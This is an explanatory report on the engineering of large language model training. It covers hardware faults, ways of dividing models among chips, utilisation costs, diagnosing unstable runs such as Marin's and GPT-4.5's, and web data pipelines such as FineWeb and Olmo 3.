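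Some faulty chips are harder to recognise because they produce wrong numbers without raising an error, which is called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) traces lasting faults of this kind to defects that factory tests missed, weak parts that fail early, and ageing. Some of these faults appear only at certain temperatures or voltages, so a suspect chip may pass a test minutes after corrupting a run. A single flipped bit can turn 3.141 into 3,248. Because the chips add their gradients together, one bad value can reach every copy of the model.

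Tyagi and colleagues injected realistic hardware faults into 7,664 small training runs and found that rare errors usually did little harm. But errors in certain parts of the chip, or with certain number formats, could ruin a run even at moderate rates. Google estimated that such an error occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 of the 678 interruptions involved silent corruption or other numerical errors. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights in a model with 2 trillion weights had jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers found the server that held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. They also built a test that runs training on fixed data with all randomness removed. Healthy servers end with identical checkpoints,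 so a checkpoint that differs reveals a faulty server.

ByteDance relies partly on Nvidia's diagnostic program, which finds only about 70% of such faults there. When everything else fails, ByteRobust searches for the faulty server by testing groups. With 24 servers numbered from 0, for example, it first splits them into six groups of four consecutive servers and reruns a reduced version of the job on each group. If the fault appears in the group holding servers 12 to 15, the software regroups all 24 so that each new group takes every sixth server. If the fault then appears in the group of 1, 7, 13 and 19, server 13 is the faulty one, because it is the only server in both groups. The reduced job keeps the original pattern of computation, which makes the fault more likely to reappear. The method works only if there is a single bad server and its fault appears in both rounds.

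A stuck chip can also be hard to find, because all the chips stop together and none reports an error. Deng and colleagues describe a defective GPU that froze a run for ten minutes until the software timed out. Standard tests found nothing, and engineers could reproduce the fault only by training a small model on several machines for more than six hours. Their system records how far each piece of data got as GPUs exchange it, and in 60% of cases it now identifies the responsible GPU within 20 seconds.

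ByteRobust deals with many of these cases without finding the exact cause. It compares what the program on each machine was doing when the run froze, then removes the whole group containing the machines that differ from the rest. In the 9,600-GPU run, it removed eight machines when one or two were at fault. Leaving thousands of GPUs idle while somebody investigates wastes more computing time than removing a few good machines.

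### Problems that small tests miss

Upstage and its partners tested their setup on two to four servers without trouble. At 60 servers, preparing to start a run took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes. The training program was supposed to read its data in long continuous stretches, but the storage system received many small, scattered requests. Each server's traffic looked normal by itself, and the model developers, cluster operators and storage company found the cause only after putting their measurements on one timeline. They gave each process its own data files, changed some storage settings and cut the delay to under eight minutes.

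In ByteDance's 9,600-GPU runs, crashes could also come from software updates made during training. Engineers kept improving the code, which raised training speed by 25% in one run and 58% in another, but each update required a restart and could introduce a bug. A crash just after an update might come from the new code or from a machine. ByteRobust first treats such a crash as a hardware fault, then goes back to the previous version of the code. It also holds non-urgent updates until the next failure, when the run has to restart anyway. The new code still crashed several times when the team first turned on training with long passages of text.

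Even rehearsing a run is hard at 100,000 GPUs. Meta wrote an emulator that imitates the full cluster on ordinary processors. It predicted that the replicas would take nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the GPUs arrived, and the real cluster matched the prediction. The emulator can't catch faults in the code that runs on the GPUs.

A newcomer can read about nearly all of these methods. The checkpoint formula is more than fifty years old, and the papers from Meta and ByteDance explain their recovery procedures in enough detail for a good engineering team to reimplement them. That is a lot of work, since ByteRobust's controller alone is about 20,000 lines of code and depends on ByteDance's internal scheduler. The settings also have to suit the cluster. ByteRobust removes a machine only after repeated network alerts, for example two within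 five minutes, because some faulty links recover by themselves. Wan and colleagues found that threshold through experience, and the number of spares depends on records a new operator doesn't have.

Lablup's account shows that operators learn which of their servers cause trouble. Of all the times a server was left out of a large job, more than half involved the same three of the 63 servers. Operators suspected certain servers, often only because training seemed slower with them, and kept them out of large jobs by giving them small ones. Automatic restarts helped with temporary faults but sometimes failed repeatedly. One job failed 30 times in a row, and on another occasion retries failed for hours because nobody had renewed the GPU licences after replacing some hardware. Loading the data and checkpoint for a restart took a median of 31 minutes on 480 GPUs, while Meta needed about 10 minutes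 to restart 98,000. The two measurements aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an experienced team can restart a run much faster.

Some of this experience is hard even for Meta to get. Salpekar and colleagues plan to check their last two improvements the next time 100,000 GPUs are available for training.

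## Why must training software be designed around the hardware it runs on?

Even a cluster that never failed would do far less work than its chips are capable of, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. The wait depends on how the developers divide the model among the chips and how fast the connections between them are, so a division that works well on one cluster can be slow on another.

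### Dividing a model among chips

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B alone need more memory than ten H100s have, and training also needs room for the gradients, the optimiser state and the intermediate results of the calculation. Developers mostly combine four ways of dividing the work:

- Data parallelism is the method behind Meta's replicas. Each chip, or group of chips, has its own copy of the model, and the copies exchange only gradients, once per step.
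- Tensor parallelism cuts up the tables of weights inside each layer, so that several chips each do part of the same multiplication. They have to combine their partial results in every layer, which requires very fast connections.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers. A chip passes its output to the next one, and the gradients come back the other way. This sends much less data, but chips stand idle while the pipeline fills and empties. Engineers call these gaps bubbles.
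- Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models. These replace the feed-forward block in most layers with many smaller blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so in each of these layers a token's data has to travel to the right chips and back.

Two further methods divide long passages of text. Large runs nearly always mix several methods, and according to *MoFa* there are so many possible mixtures that finding a good one by trial and error is expensive. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) showed how to combine the first three methods, and reported training steps for a model with a trillion weights on 3,072 GPUs at 52% of the chips' theoretical speed.

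The delay between GPUs grows with distance. Salpekar and colleagues report that in Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster, the delay between racks is 7 times the delay within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones of the same building and 30 times between buildings. Meta therefore keeps each replica, whose chips exchange data throughout every step, in one building.

### What a lower speed costs

The usual measure of how well a cluster works is model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and MFU is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into operations the model needs:

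$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{operations per token}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak operations per second}}$$

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) reports that a chip can appear fully busy while it waits for data from its own memory, which lowers its MFU.

The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips. Training processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or 3.16 million a second, and each token took about 250 billion operations. Each chip therefore performed about 385 trillion operations a second out of a peak of 989 trillion, an MFU of 39%.

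Llama 3.1 405B needed 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and Meta's H100s ran at slightly over 40% of their peak, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) also gives as 989 trillion operations a second. On 16,384 of these chips, at $2 per chip-hour and with no interruptions, pre-training at different levels of MFU would take:

| MFU | Days | Cost |
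|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | $71 million |
| 40% | 68 | $53 million |
| 50% | 54 | $43 million |

If hardware utilization falls from 40% to 30%, training takes more than three weeks longer and costs about $18 million more. Raising it to 50% instead saves two weeks and about $11 million.

Small differences between published utilization figures mean little, because teams count operations differently. DeepSeek reports both 38.9% and 43.7% for the same run. Attention compares each token only with earlier ones, so about half of the full grid of comparisons is unnecessary, and only the 43.7% figure counts that half. Both figures are percentages of the chip's peak speed for two-byte numbers, although DeepSeek did most of the multiplication with one-byte numbers, which the chip can in theory process twice as fast.

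*MegaScale* (2024) describes a training system built by ByteDance's engineers that reached 55.2% of the GPUs' peak computing speed with a model of 175 billion weights on 12,288 GPUs. That was 1.34 times what they got from Megatron-LM, the software that Narayanan and colleagues had described, which puts Megatron-LM at about 41%. The gain would shorten a training run by a quarter. To get it, the ByteDance team changed the network settings, the data pipeline, and parts of the model and the optimiser.

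### How DeepSeek-V3 fits its cluster

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia altered to comply with regulations. The H800 exchanges data with other GPUs in the same server at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* how the team designed around this slower connection.

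In practice, an H800 can send about 160 gigabytes a second to another GPU in its server and about 40 to a GPU in another server. The connections inside the server were too slow for efficient tensor parallelism, so the team didn't use it. They divided the layers into 16 groups and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Each server has eight fast network cards to make up for the reduced bandwidth inside it.

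The expert layout shows most clearly how a cluster can shape a model. Each layer of experts has one that every token uses and 256 others, from which the model picks eight for each token. With 32 of those experts on each server, a token's eight could be on eight different servers, and its data would have to cross the slow network eight times. The team therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The data crosses the network once per server, and faster connections inside the server carry it to the right GPUs. This limit is part of the model and can change which experts process a token. The same model designed for servers of a different size would probably have a different limit.

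Even so, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), moving this data between servers takes about as long as the computation, so chips that did one and then the other would compute only about half the time. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe that pairs a forward pass on one piece of text with a backward pass on another, so that a chip can compute for one while it moves data for the other. DualPipe also feeds text into the pipeline from both ends, which shortens the bubbles, though they still take up about 2 of the 20 seconds in each step. Handling the traffic also occupies up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip.

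DeepSeek halves the traffic of sending tokens to their experts by using one-byte numbers instead of two-byte ones. The results come back as two-byte numbers, because errors matter more there. One-byte numbers cover only a narrow range, and a single very large value can spoil the precision of everything scaled along with it, so the team scaled the numbers in small groups. The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up one-byte products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek's software copies the running total to more precise registers after every 128 products. The team first tested these methods on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from two-byte training.

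The team also invented a one-byte number format that trained more accurately than the standard ones in tests on models of about 7 billion weights. They dropped it because the H800 took too long to convert numbers into the new format and back.

The network is also unusual in that each of the eight GPUs in a server connects to a separate network. This lets two layers of switches serve up to 16,384 GPUs, where a conventional design would need three, and cuts the estimated cost per connection from about $7,500 to $4,400. When Zhao and colleagues compared it with a single network on the real cluster, a training step took 19.93 seconds instead of 19.95, so the design saves money but barely changes training speed. DeepSeek never built it to full size because of "policy and regulatory constraints", according to Zhao and colleagues.

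The attention design deals with a shortage of memory when the model generates text, and has less to do with the connections between chips. For each new token, the chip has to read stored numbers about all the earlier ones. Llama 3.1 405B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 126 layers, or 516 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version with 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers, or 70 kilobytes per token. DeepSeek had already used this method in its previous model.

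DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours, about a tenth of the figure calculated above for Llama. Nearly all of the reduction comes from using only a few experts at a time, which cuts the operations per token to about a tenth of Llama's. The engineering kept MFU about the same as Llama's despite the extra traffic. Without that engineering, the design would have lost much of its advantage.

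### When the hardware changes

Even within one cluster, the hardware's performance changes over time. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) points out that the libraries that move data between chips plan their routes once, as though every connection will always run at full speed. But a connection can slow down for an hour or more without failing, for example because of overheating or a worn optical link, and it then holds up the others just as a slow chip does.

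Their library times the transfers that training makes anyway. When a connection stays slow, the library works out new routes and switches to them in about 12 milliseconds. They report training up to 4.99 times faster than with fixed routes, but that figure comes from simulations with badly degraded links. Their hardware tests used eight GPUs.

A new generation of chips can make old engineering unnecessary. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which followed the H100 and H800, can scale numbers in small groups in hardware, while DeepSeek had to do this in software. Some Blackwell systems also connect 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes a second in each direction. Zhao and colleagues calculate that sending a small batch of tokens to its experts and back would take 7 millionths of a second on such a system, versus 121 on their own network. A team with such a system would have much less reason to limit each token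 to four servers.

Moving to another company's chips requires changing more of the software. Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and Intel each have their own library for moving data between chips. Huawei's Ascend chips also need Huawei's compiler and library of basic operations, and an add-on that connects them to PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write models. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The Ascend code replaces large parts of the original, and which features work depends on the version. The paper is about running models, but training uses the same lower layers of software, so it probably has some of the same problems.

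*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) includes a small training test on one server of eight Ascend chips. The researchers fine-tuned a model of 7 billion weights, but they had to turn off PyTorch's compiler, which the chips didn't support, generate text without tensor parallelism, and change part of the model's code.

The strongest evidence that large training runs work on these chips comes from Huawei itself. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), its Pangu Team describe training a mixture-of-experts model of about the same size as DeepSeek-V3 on about 6,000 Ascend chips. They started from a similar design and changed a good deal of it:

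| | DeepSeek-V3 | Pangu Ultra MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 Nvidia H800 | about 6,000 Huawei Ascend |
| Weights | 671 billion | 718 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Width | 7,168 | 7,680 |
| Experts to choose from | 256, using 8 | 256, using 8 |
| Compressed attention | Yes | Yes |
| Tensor parallelism | None | 8-way |
| Pipeline parallelism | 16-way | 16-way |
| Expert parallelism | 64-way | 4-way |
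| MFU | 39% or 44% | 30% |
| Tokens per second | 3.16 million | 1.46 million |

Huawei's team chose these settings by simulating about 10,000 combinations. One of the best eight had the same number of layers, width and number of experts as DeepSeek-V3, but a wider model was faster. Ascend chips compute quickly relative to how fast they move data, which suits a wider model because it does more computation for each number it moves. In the simulations, narrowing the model reduced its speed by 4% to 25%. The team also divided the model among chips using tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek had avoided.

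Huawei's team improved its MFU from 18.9% to 30.0%. At 18.9%, the same run would have needed 1.6 times as many chip-hours. The team was working on its own company's chips, so another company might start lower and take longer to improve.

MFU also does not show differences between the chips. DeepSeek's cluster processed about six times as many tokens per chip as Huawei's. A little of the gap comes from Huawei's slightly larger model, and some comes from DeepSeek's use of one-byte arithmetic. Much of the rest probably comes from the speed of the chips, which better software cannot change.

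These accounts can't show how often such moves fail. A company that abandons a training run on unfamiliar chips has little reason to publish what went wrong, so the published record is probably too optimistic.

Even good chips from the usual supplier may be a poor fit for the work. Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026), in *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, describe servers that Meta ordered from Nvidia with one GPU for each ordinary processor, instead of the two that other customers had. This suited the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, but linking 72 GPUs then took two racks and extra cabling. They estimate that the servers cost 14% more over their lifetime than the standard version and were worse for training language models. Meta went back to the standard design in the next generation. The article is openly critical of Meta.

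Huawei's team kept the compressed attention and the number of experts in its model, which suggests that the general ideas in a design carry over well to other hardware. Somebody with a frontier model's weights already has most of these choices, but would have to choose the model's width and its division among chips again for their own cluster, and write or adapt the code that moves the data. Doing this badly would mainly use extra chip-hours, so a team with plenty of chips could accept a poor fit.

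With simulation, the search takes less computing time. When Huawei's team checked its simulator on a small model with 128 chips, the predicted step time was 11% too low. When the team later checked it against the full run, the prediction was 10% too low. But a simulator needs accurate measurements of the cluster, and some of those are hard to get in advance. *MoFa* measures connection speeds on a small number of machines, then applies a correction, based on experience, for how much they drop on a large cluster. A team building its first large cluster would have to guess that correction until the machines were running.

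## How do training runs become unstable, and how do teams find the cause?

A cluster can run at full speed without a single fault and still produce a bad model. The number engineers watch most closely for signs of trouble is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability *p*, the loss for that token is −ln *p*. The loss for a training step is the average over all *n* tokens in the batch:

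$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

A model that gave equal probability to each of 128,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.8. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a detailed record of training a small model on 400 billion tokens, gives a final loss of 2.60, so the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 7%.

A loss curve plots the loss against the amount of training. It falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly. After the first 5 billion tokens, the OPEN-1B team fitted its curve with a power law, $L(T) = A\,T^{-\alpha}$, where *T* is the number of tokens processed, so each doubling of *T* lowers the loss by the same percentage. The team judged progress only by the loss on text held out of training and used the training curve only to check stability.

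### What goes wrong with the curve

A sudden jump in the loss can be a spike, from which the model recovers, or the start of a divergence, in which the loss keeps rising, and the team has to guess which one it is seeing. *K2-V2* (2025), on a later version of the open model K2 (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2), describes software that goes back to an earlier checkpoint only when a spike is wide, because narrow ones often correct themselves and every restart wastes computing time. Most of that model's instability came in the first 30% of training.

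The loss can also drift upwards slowly. Marin, a project that develops its models in public, had this problem late in training an 8-billion-weight model, once the learning rate was very low. Marin's *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill* traces the drift to the model's last table, which scores every possible next token. The software turns these scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by their sum, *Z*. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training does little to stop the scores from growing. The team added a penalty of α(log *Z*)<sup>2</sup> to the loss, which Marin's *ZLoss vs Not 1 4B* describes as a common way to prevent divergence. A quick test with the penalty showed no drift, and the full run then worked too.

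The hardest case to notice is a run that looks healthy but learns too little. *Numbat* (2026) describes such a run, which used machine-learning software written from scratch. The loss fell and nothing crashed, but the model stayed at about a fifth of its target score for 43 passes through the data, or a day and a half of computing, before anybody noticed. A team can catch this only if it knows what result to expect. Marin now publishes a predicted loss before some runs. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 for a large mixture-of-experts model and achieved a lower one.

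### Where the trouble comes from

Teams usually suspect the learning rate first. A gradient gives the right direction only close to the current weights. If the learning rate is too high, a step can take the model somewhere worse, where the gradient is larger and the next step is longer still. Developers therefore clip gradients, shrinking any that exceed a set size. Abrupt changes to the schedule can also make training unstable. In *Musec* (2026), the loss of a small test model spiked with every optimiser near step 400, when the schedule simultaneously raised the learning rate by 52%, doubled the batch size and widened the span of text the model could attend to.

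Training can become unstable when attention scores grow too large. The model computes a query for each token and a key for each earlier one, and multiplies them to get a score that decides how much the token draws on the earlier one. If one score becomes far larger than the rest, the token draws on almost nothing else, and the gradients can spike. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which the largest score grew steadily during training, often almost linearly.

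Very large and very small numbers are more likely to cause problems in low-precision arithmetic. The older two-byte format, FP16, can't represent numbers above 65,504 and rounds very small values to zero. Training software compensates by multiplying the loss by a scaling factor before computing the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor. It lowers the factor whenever a value overflows. A weight update can also be too small to change the stored weight. The K2-V2 team saw the overall size of the weights stop changing when the learning rate fell below 1.5 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, and suspected that the cause was limited numerical precision.

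Bad data, software bugs and chips that silently produce wrong numbers can cause the same symptoms.

### Separating the causes

Teams narrow down the cause with a few checks, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Reload a checkpoint from before the trouble and repeat the same steps with the same data and random numbers. If the results differ, suspect a chip or a bug that depends on timing. The OPEN-1B team did this at every restart by comparing hashes, short fingerprints of the results, for the steps it repeated.
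2. If the trouble returns at the same step, replay that batch by itself, then continue without it. If the trouble goes away, the batch is the likely cause.
3. Look at the held-out loss. If it stays steady while the training loss jumps, the training data has probably changed and the model is fine.
4. Change one setting, such as the learning rate or the number format, and run again.
5. Compare the run with a smaller one, or with one that uses software known to work.

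*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning, explains why the fourth step involves only one setting: a team that changes five things at once can't tell which one helped. The run it describes went through six versions, and the last was stable for 146 steps but still wasn't learning.

Replaying steps also helps catch bugs before a long run. According to Argonne National Laboratory's slides *pretraining llms* (2026), the laboratory maintains its own version of a public training program and brought in outside changes 46 times in seven weeks. After each update, it repeats 50 steps and checks that the loss, gradient size and peak memory use exactly match the earlier run. If they don't, engineers find the responsible change by repeatedly halving the list of candidates.

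These checks work best when there is only one fault. In the Numbat run, the way the software set the starting weights worsened a problem with switching between number formats. Together, the two faults made the loss-scaling factor collapse, which froze training. A control run in four-byte numbers recovered by itself within seven steps, which hid the problem. The developers now automatically compare every pass through the data with a run of the reference software.

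### OPT-175B

Meta's OPT-175B, published in 2022 with the engineers' logbook, is an early public example of a team manually recovering an unstable training run. *OPT* (2022) reports that when the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. This worked when the checkpoint's loss-scaling factor was still at least 1 and the activations, the intermediate results inside the model, shrank after that point instead of growing. Early in the run, the team also lowered the gradient limit from 1.0 to 0.3.

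The run continued, but these measures dealt with symptoms, and the learning rate followed a path nobody had planned. *Interactive Training* (2025), which proposes a tool for adjusting runs in progress, notes that different experts might intervene differently in the same run and get different models.

### Marin's 32-billion-weight run

In 2025 Marin scaled up the recipe from its 8-billion-weight model to 32 billion weights. The loss spiked much more often than before. Marin's retrospective recalls that some outsiders told the team the run was doomed, while others thought the curve looked acceptable. The model recovered quickly each time and, as the working notes by Marin explain, was well ahead of earlier models for the same amount of computing. The team carried on and tried to tame the spikes:

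- The gradient's size was normally about 0.2, and larger gradients often came just before a spike. At step 56,400 the team cut the limit from 1.0 to 0.2, but the spikes continued.
- Unusually large changes to the weights came even earlier than the large gradients. At about step 72,200 the team began shrinking any change more than two standard deviations above the recent average. Somebody then accidentally turned this off for several thousand steps.
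- On a tip from a researcher who had worked on OLMo, the team also began skipping such changes entirely.

By step 80,000 the team could no longer control the loss spikes. Engineers rebuilt the optimiser state, which helped for a few thousand steps. They then switched to Muon, a newer optimiser, but the loss spiked a little later and then climbed. The team concluded that the fault was in the model's attention design.

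The team fixed the problem with QK-Norm, which rescales queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them, so the scores can't grow without limit. They kept the weights from step 80,000, added QK-Norm and gradually raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped, then recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or 300 steps, and the spikes stopped.

Other teams had already recommended QK-Norm, but Marin left it out because its 8-billion-weight model and a 70-billion-weight trial had both been stable without it, as apparently had Meta's much larger Llama 3. Comparing its run with smaller or even larger ones would not have revealed the risk.

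Near step 190,000 the training loss suddenly moved to a new level and stayed there, but the held-out loss didn't change. This time the team suspected the data. To shuffle it cheaply, the software read item number

$$p(x) = (a x + b) \bmod N$$

at position *x*, where *N* is the number of items. If *a* is small, neighbouring positions read neighbouring items, so a batch may contain too much similar text. The team went back to step 160,000 and used a better shuffle, and the shift disappeared. It also replaced some mathematics data, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean, though the held-out losses improved across the board. The abandoned stretch had used 1.07 trillion tokens, about a sixth of what went into the finished model.

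### Kimi K2 and clipping attention scores

The Chinese company Moonshot dealt with growing attention scores differently in Kimi K2, its 2025 model. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the company's method, QK-Clip, which is part of MuonClip, a modified version of Muon. After an update, the software finds the largest score in each attention head. If that score exceeds a threshold, it shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. For example, if the threshold is 100 and a score reaches 400, halving both sets of weights brings it back to 100.

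Other teams have copied the idea, but each has had to adapt it:

| Team or test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 100 |
| Motif 3, main pre-training | 100 |
| Motif 3, training on long passages | 200 |
| DriveZero, a driving model | 1,000 |
| MUON-RT's test, fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model | 1.1 times the largest score in the first 10 steps |

*Motif 3* (2026) shows that the check takes engineering. The fast attention software that most developers use never stores the full grid of scores, and recomputing it in every layer would take a lot of computation. But the software already tracks the largest score in each row, so Motif's developers combine these row maximums into one number per attention head, which takes almost no extra computation. They check that number every 10 steps.

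*DriveZero* (2026) reports that clipping removed loss spikes. Clipping also held scores to 995, while they reached 5,125 with QK-Norm, and made the model more accurate after conversion to two-byte numbers. But *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found that scores of about 4,800 in an existing model hardly changed during fine-tuning, so clipping wasn't needed. High scores may therefore matter less than growing ones. *Musec*, which proposes a rival method, found that MuonClip was steadier than plain Muon but still failed on two small models at the highest learning rate.

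### The bug in GPT-4.5's training run

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. That April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the training run with Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam, three of the people responsible for it. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* reproduces extracts from the conversation with comments, and Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* gives machine-generated notes with quotations. Both contain transcription errors but agree on the main points.

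OpenAI's team had prepared for about a year, including several very large test runs, and still started with unresolved problems. One was a crash that happened about once every hundred or thousand steps, which Tootoonchian called "something very easy to dismiss". The engineers had tools to distinguish hardware faults from bugs, but they disagreed about the cause of this crash and voted on the likely candidates. The actual cause, a bug in PyTorch's summation function, got the fewest votes. OpenAI mostly used other routines and fell back on PyTorch's for unusual cases, and an engineer reading the code noticed that the run was using a path that most people never reach. Fixing the bug also resolved several others that had seemed unrelated.

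The team also said they watched the run for unexpected trends and often had to guess whether it was healthy. About half the time, something that looked really bad turned out to be fine.

GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and nearly all of OpenAI's effort. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, which credits Business Insider, Paino thought that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4. His evidence was GPT-4o, a model of similar ability that a much smaller group had trained with methods from the GPT-4.5 project. Selsam added that knowing somebody has already done something makes it much easier to do. The estimate is for people inside OpenAI, who would start with software that hundreds of colleagues had built and debugged. An outsider with only the weights would need more people, though nobody in the conversation estimated how many.

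### What a published fix leaves out

Someone who has a frontier model's weights can see some of these fixes without reading about them. QK-Norm usually adds small tables to the weight file, and they can run the model to measure how large its attention scores get. But a penalty on the output scores, a better shuffle or a limit on gradients leaves no obvious trace in the weights. They would learn from Marin's retrospective to try QK-Norm from the start, which might save 80,000 steps of trouble.

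It wouldn't help them decide what to do about a new symptom. Marin's team had to decide whether spikes that always went away were a reason to stop, and it received contradictory advice. Unlike a newcomer, a team that has trained at the same scale before knows what a normal curve looks like there. Still, the vote at OpenAI suggests that experience is a poor guide to the cause of a new bug. A newcomer could also take a rare crash seriously and read the code.

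## What does a training data pipeline involve?

A model's quality also depends on the text it learns from. Most of that text comes from the web, where useful text is mixed with spam, navigation menus and duplicate pages. A data pipeline is the series of programs that turns this material into training text, and its developers have to decide what to discard at each step.

Companies with frontier models publish little about their pipelines, so the best accounts come from open projects. Two appeared in 2024. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how Hugging Face produced 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text, and Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compare ways of filtering a shared pool of 240 trillion. The fullest recent account is the one Ettinger and colleagues give of the data for Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its web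 pages dwindled like this:

| Step | Web pages left |
|---|---|
| Collecting 104 snapshots of the web | 252.6 billion |
| Applying simple rules against spam, odd lengths, repetition and languages other than English | 38.8 billion |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Choosing the training mix | 3.15 billion |

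Ai2 ended up using about one page in eighty.

### How developers test a choice

Reading samples gives only a rough idea of how good a dataset is, so developers run ablations, experiments that change one ingredient to measure its effect. They train small models that are identical except for their training data, then compare their scores on the same tests. Penedo and colleagues trained two models on different random samples of each version of the data and averaged their scores to reduce the effect of chance. They trained more than 70 models, most with 1.7 billion weights, using about 80,000 H100 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $160,000, or about 6% of the cost of training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3.

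Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments. One trial of a 7-billion-weight model took 3,700 chip-hours, so they checked whether smaller models would rank datasets the same way. Across ten datasets, the scores of 1.4-billion-weight models, which took 240 chip-hours each, correlated at 0.96 with those of the 7-billion-weight models. For 0.4-billion-weight models, the correlation was 0.84. Developers can therefore do most of their dataset selection with smaller models, at least when the final model has no more than 7 billion weights. The team trained nothing larger and lacked the computing time to measure how much results vary between repeated runs.

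Running a finished pipeline takes little computing by comparison. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an earlier Ai2 dataset, reports that a standard set of filters takes 122 processor-hours per terabyte. At that rate, a server with 192 processors would filter Dolma's 200 terabytes of raw files in a little over five days.

### Collecting pages and extracting the text

Most open projects start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that dates back to 2007. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers, which takes money and expertise. Ai2 used Common Crawl for most of its web pages but ran a crawler for academic papers. That crawler followed websites' published rules, did not bypass paywalls, and collected 238 million PDFs.

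A web page arrives as code, and a program has to extract the text without the menus and buttons. Common Crawl supplies text it has already extracted, which many older datasets used. Li and colleagues trained the same small model on that text and on text from two stricter extraction programs. On their average of 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored 20.7 with Common Crawl's text and 24.1 and 24.5 with text from the other two programs. They chose the program that led to the 24.1 score because it ran eight times as fast as the other.

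Personal information is another problem with PDFs. A conference paper and a bank statement may both show somebody's name and employer, but only the paper is meant to be public. Ai2 had people work out which types of document are meant to be public and which are not, then used two small models to sort the files, which removed 4.9% of them.

### Removing duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, the usual method is MinHash, which computes a set of short codes from each page's overlapping runs of words. The codes have a useful property: the chance that two pages share any given code equals *s*, the number of runs they have in common divided by the number of different runs in both. Penedo and colleagues used runs of five words and 112 codes in 14 groups of eight, and treated two pages as copies if all eight codes in any group matched. The chance of that is

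$$P = 1 - (1 - s^{8})^{14}$$

which is 5% for pages with *s* = 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and almost 100% at 0.9. Somebody has to choose the 8 and the 14, which set how similar two pages may be before one of them goes.

A harder decision is whether to remove copies within each snapshot of the web or across all of them. Penedo and colleagues first searched across all 96, starting with the newest and working backwards. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and barely improved the model. To find out why, they trained one model on the pages kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the pages discarded from it, after removing copies among the discarded pages. The discarded pages produced the better model. The kept pages contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, probably because good pages tend to stay online and turn up again in later snapshots. The team then removed copies only within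 each snapshot, which left five times as much data and gave better scores.

Ettinger and colleagues later removed duplicates across all their snapshots anyway, and then deliberately repeated the best pages. In one example, they discard the lowest-rated 40% of pages and use the top 5% seven times. Someone who copied the removal step without the repetition would probably run into the same problem as Hugging Face.

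### Judging quality

Penedo and colleagues compared more than 50 statistics, such as the share of lines that end in punctuation, between a good dataset and a bad one, and used the differences to draw up 16 simple filtering rules. They tested these with trial models and kept three, which together removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

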